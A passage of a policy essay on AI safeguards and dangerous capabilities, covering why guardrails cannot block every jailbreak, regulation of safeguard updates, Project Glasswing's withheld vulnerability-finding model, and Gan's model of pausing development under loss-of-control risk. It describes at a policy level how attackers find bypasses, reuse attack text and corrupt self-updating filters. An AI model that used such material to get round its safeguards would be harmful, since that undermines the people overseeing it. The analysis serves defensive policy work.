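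Vassilev infers that some harmful prompt will get past any set of guardrails. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because T is about the length of the shortest program that can produce the prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocked everything would be useless, but it would let no harmful prompt through.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail on the programs an AI agent tries to run can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour without also blocking some safe ones. It also proves that no finite list of banned programs can cover all the dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many. A cautious guardrail that blocks some safe programs as well remains possible.

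Updates can still help. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method of attack, and that a new rule may stop prompts that worked against the old rules. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender who keeps finding and blocking attacks can eventually block every attack in a finite set. If the set keeps growing, the defender can still block each attack eventually, but there may always be another that isn't yet blocked.

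NIST therefore advises developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when one fails. The aim is to make finding a new bypass cost more than attackers can afford. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker gives up when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses before the attacker does, and μ is the rate at which it repairs them after a break-in. The attacker's gain per day of access is v, r is how quickly a unit of the attacker's effort finds a weakness, and c is the cost of that effort. Because the defender's two rates are multiplied, a developer that finds weaknesses half as fast can make up for it by repairing break-ins twice as fast. The values in the model are invented, so a developer can't use it to decide how much to spend.

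### Permission, publication and inspection

Requiring approval for every change to a safeguard would take away developers' main advantage, which is that they can update quickly. If Sangfor had needed a 151-day review, the median for AI medical devices, an update ready in mid-April would not have come into use until mid-September, and customers would have been exposed to a known threat all summer.

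The case for approval is better when a developer launches a new model. Holding back a repair leaves people exposed to a danger that already exists, while holding back a new model mostly delays its benefits. The tests need not take months either, since AISI's experts found a serious weakness within a working day. (Limits on developing the models themselves raise other questions.)

Existing laws mostly require developers to publish and report information rather than seek permission. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release. They must update the report if their reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, and they must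 report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The code largely lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, a weakness it shares with the draft European standard on risk management. But the code generally calls for developers to bring in independent evaluators, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since August 2026. Whether these measures are enough depends on the AI Office having staff who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one.

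California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Changing a separate filter probably wouldn't count as modifying the model, so the law doesn't slow such repairs. Published reports can still be flawed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. METR could identify this problem because it had a report to examine. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they publish.

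New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but generally gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A quick report can warn others while an attack is still spreading, but it may also spread the attack. In Tensor Trust, players who could read the text of an attack that had beaten them used it against somebody else within a week in 10 per cent of cases. They used similar attacks that they had not received in 0.03 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe an attack's technique without giving its full text. Confidential reports to a state office carry less risk than public ones, but other developers learn of the problem only if the office passes on a warning.

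Incident laws also apply too late to cover most failures of safeguards. California's definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. A universal bypass that a researcher finds in seven hours would probably not qualify, although other developers could learn from such a near miss.

Licensing would go further. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a licence to deploy the most capable models, and the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body the same year. Requiring a licence for each version could create a queue like the one for certified cryptography, and large companies could withstand the wait better than smaller competitors. The regulator could avoid much of this by licensing the developer and its procedures instead of each version. The licence could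 include a pre-approved change plan, like those for AI medical devices. Small companies above the threshold for needing a licence would still have to pay for the procedures, so the level of that threshold would matter a great deal.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. A private regulator could probably revise its tests much faster than a legislature or a standards committee.

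The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the banks' mortgage investments, and the agencies gave bad investments high ratings. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators and be able to withdraw their licences. This supervision works best when bad results show up quickly. Catastrophes are too rare to judge regulators by, but a government could have its own testers attack the models that each regulator oversees and compare how long the safeguards last. AISI already makes this kind of measurement.

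### Who checks a quick update

A quick update can make a safeguard worse, for example by blocking legitimate medical questions or reopening a weakness that an earlier update had closed. The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require anyone outside the company to check an ordinary filter update before it takes effect, and so leave that check to the developer.

Sangfor releases a retrained filter only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. It compares each filter only with the previous version, so small losses could add up, as they could with medical devices. In this case, the score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 after its own update to 96.2 at the end. Comparing each update with the best earlier version as well would prevent small losses from adding up unnoticed, with almost no extra effort.

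Majumdar and Chavan suggest a stricter test. The developer keeps a growing list of attacks that the filter must block and a second list of harmless requests that it must allow, and every update has to handle both lists correctly. Without the second list, a filter that blocked everything would pass. The test is fast enough to run on every update, but it can't detect a new weakness that neither list covers, and the developer chooses what goes on them.

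Automatic repair brings its own risks. Le and colleagues used the same underlying model to answer requests and to judge whether the answers were harmful, so the judge may share the answering model's blind spots. They also cite research showing that attackers can corrupt what a self-updating system learns. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat before retraining starts, partly to make such corruption harder. This protection seems worth the two hours of human work.

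Government testers could provide a more independent check. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let AISI and its American counterpart test their safeguards in 2025. AISI says its work with the two companies on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. But these tests require the developer's consent, and a small team of experts can't spend seven hours on every update from every company.

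A regulator could test a sample of safeguard updates after release instead of approving each one beforehand. The developer would release each update in stages, keep the old version ready to restore, and record what it had changed. Within a few days, outside testers would try some of the updates against attacks the developer had not seen. The testers would catch some mistakes late, but the developer could release urgent repairs without waiting for them. If a developer's updates kept failing these tests, the regulator could require it to get approval before releasing any more.

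## Slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

A developer's safeguards cover only its own models. If another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can modify it to stop refusing harmful requests. People then depend on defences outside the model, such as patched software or stockpiled masks. If nobody can build or approve those defences faster, the remaining option is to delay attackers' access to the capability.

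### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available to prepare such defences an "adaptation buffer". It lasts from the first demonstration of a dangerous capability until that capability is widely available. Toner would start it earlier, as soon as there is a clear forecast that the capability is coming.

The buffer is temporary because the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls, even though the best model costs more to train every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would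 cost $100,000 in six years.

Toner therefore expects any attempt to permanently contain a capability to fail, and to become more intrusive as it fails. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

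Delaying the spread by months or a few years is more realistic. Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping new models private for a while, and start sooner by testing early for dangerous abilities. If defenders act on the warning, a month gained by early testing helps them as much as a month's delay in release, without burdening legitimate users.

Bernardi and colleagues describe how to use the time gained by slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving them access to secret designs. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that criminals attempt fewer attacks. It can require a second employee to approve access to sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also store false designs among the real ones, so that a successful thief gains less. These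 measures work whichever model the criminals use, so they should stay effective longer than a filter trained on known attacks.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest test of the idea so far began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

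A rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared within weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had completed it at all. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on shorter expert-level tasks, passing 71.4 per cent to Mythos Preview's 68.6 per cent. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3, so Anthropic may have kept some of its lead.

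This was surprisingly quick, given that Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks. The buffer ends when attackers can get a similar model without working safeguards. GPT-5.5 did not end it, because OpenAI could still filter requests and ban accounts.

The count of repairs closest in date to GPT-5.5's arrival is from 22 May. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not give the total number fixed, although Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

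More is known about open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for 22 May, three weeks after AISI's report on GPT-5.5. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for about 6 per cent of them (97). The later figures below come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck.

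| Date in 2026 | Suspected open-source flaws | Recorded fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Anthropic's public list almost certainly misses some fixes. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws that it could trace to Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes. Even so, the model was finding flaws far faster than maintainers were fixing them.

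VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because attackers use less than 1 per cent of all published flaws, and the figure would also be low if the project had helped defenders fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

### Criticisms of early access

Anthropic acknowledges that the main bottleneck is repairing flaws, and reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

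Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34 of them. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were minor. Anthropic's record was much better on flaws that the model had rated as serious and that people, mostly at outside security firms, had then checked. About 91 per cent of those were real. But checking is slow, and in October Anthropic began offering maintainers a tool for requesting scans and sorting through the results themselves.

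Outsiders can't easily judge Project Glasswing either. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but it could still let an independent auditor check the totals.

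Another complaint is that access was unequal. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) notes that the first partners were mostly large American companies. Hospitals, water utilities and ports run critical systems with small security teams, and would struggle to use such a model even if they had it. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it merged the project with another programme to create three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

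Holding back a model also delays its benefits, which for a general-purpose model may include medical research unrelated to hacking. Ee and Kraprayoon accept this delay, provided that somebody uses the time well. They cite China's experience with COVID-19 as a warning. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but too few vulnerable older people were vaccinated in that time, and many died when the controls ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools that ordinary hospitals and utilities can use, and for engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

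### How long the buffer lasts

Open-weight models give the best estimate of how long the buffer lasts, because their developers can't withdraw them or control who uses them. In July 2026, AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models had four to five months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Open-weight models are further behind on complete attacks. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 did about as well in the 32-step simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which was about seven months older. NIST later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

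A buffer of four to eight months is therefore a reasonable guess for hacking. Counted from April 2026, that would give attackers an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and December. But AISI cautions that the earlier gaps don't show whether open-weight models will match the recent jump in ability. The gap could also be quite different in other fields, such as biology.

The table compares this with how long some defences have taken.

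| Defence | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious open-source flaw | 2 weeks on average |
| Fully patching an organisation against a flaw already in use | 43 days (median) |
| Producing doses of an updated influenza vaccine | At least 6 months |
| Certifying OpenSSL's post-quantum module after submission | 13 months |
| Taking a new antibiotic from discovery to approval | 10 to 15 years |

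A single software flaw fits easily within the buffer, but thousands do not. In early November, Anthropic's public list contained about 5,060 open-source findings that nobody had fixed, withdrawn or marked as duplicates. If maintainers fixed 63 a month, the rate at which VulnCheck traced published flaws to Anthropic, clearing the list would take almost seven years. Even if more than half of the reports were wrong, as at curl, it would take about three years. Maintainers should start with the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, and AI-written patches may speed up the rest if somebody tests them properly.

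### Biological defence

The imbalance is greater in biology because the makers of vaccines and drugs have to show in trials that their products are safe and effective, and also that they can produce every batch to the same standard. An attacker can use a biological weapon without trials or anyone's permission, and doesn't care about side effects.

Vaccines are especially hard to test against a pathogen that nobody has released yet, because there are no patients in whom to measure protection and deliberately infecting volunteers with a deadly disease would be unethical. Regulators would have to rely on animal experiments or antibody levels. Even removing most of the approval lag might not be enough, because production can still delay doses, as it did in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

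Attackers face delays too, though not legal ones. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures don't need clinical trials, and they slow attackers directly.

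Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring, neither of which requires trials. A good mask also works against airborne pathogens nobody has identified yet. Broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal influenza vaccine would need trials, but researchers could run many of them now, using viruses that already circulate. Most of the approval lag would then be over before an attack. This seems a better use of the buffer than planning to develop a specific vaccine after an attack starts.

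### Slowing development itself

Restricting access does little about a model that its own developer can't control, and Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't apply to that danger. Proposals to slow the development of the most capable models are meant to address it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is a temporary pause. Another would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. A third would let outside assessors enforce a limit on each company's risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that slower progress could give safety researchers an extra year or two.

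The delay can't last indefinitely, because rivals would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if the leading developers stopped completely. A slowdown that applied only to the leaders could also shorten the adaptation buffer. The next dangerous capability would arrive later, but less time might pass before others had it too.

Gan modelled whether a regulator could promise both a limit on risk and a limit on delay. In the model, the danger in any month is

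(danger from running the current model + danger from advancing × speed of advance) × e^(-S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger. A pause removes the danger from advancing, but the current model stays in use and remains dangerous.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control along the way. The regulator allows at most 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. To stay under the risk limit, safety researchers must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If safety research were only half as productive,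 the work would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the risk limit and the delay limit.

Under the most cautious policy that Gan examined, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, it needs only an eighth of that power to advance the models, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The developer can keep both promises this way if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers would receive no service for 30 months and would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

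A late delay can raise the risk. Gan calculates the benefit of pausing for a short time, per month, as

m × A - w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from keeping the current model running. At the start of the scenario, w is tiny and A is large, so a pause helps a lot. If developers keep safety research at its usual share of computing, the benefit of pausing turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous, and little of the path remains where new safety knowledge could reduce danger.

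If safety research achieves nothing, even a slowdown throughout the period can do harm, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model. In that case, cutting the computing power used to advance the models to 7.7 per cent of its normal level raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use AI models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end.

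Delaying late sometimes helps. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the best time to start a one-year pause is month 9. A late delay can also help if the danger continues after the final model arrives, because the extra knowledge then protects people for longer.

These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments and from assumptions that Gan added. Some other forecasts of catastrophe are far lower, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The result about timing is more useful than any of the percentages. Governments can justify a pause most easily once models are plainly dangerous, but by then it may be too late for a pause to help.

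### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat a policy of restricting access. To keep such a policy working, governments would have to control open-weight models and perhaps license every release. That would burden companies and researchers who had harmed nobody.

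For opponents of restricting dangerous AI capabilities, the best historical example is automated tools for finding software flaws. For years, anyone has been able to download these tools, which are far better than unaided people at some kinds of search. Attackers used them, but so did defenders, who had better access to their own systems and could fix what they found. Another example is strong encryption, which the American government tried to restrict before it became the basis of online banking and shopping.

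The main objection is that building resilience also takes time. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all of these. They also accept that early computer worms and attacks on websites did a lot of damage before defences improved. If attackers get a new capability within eight months, defenders may have much less time to adjust than they had with earlier tools.

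Short restrictions can complement efforts to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Toner wants large investments in defence during any delay. As with antibiotic stewardship, a restriction is most useful if people use the time to prepare for what follows. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether governments would let a temporary restriction end.

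Developers could reduce that worry by saying in advance what would end a period of limited access. They might release a model like Mythos Preview once maintainers had fixed, say, 80 per cent of the confirmed critical flaws in the most widely used software. They would also need to set a final date, so that slow repairs could not delay its release indefinitely.
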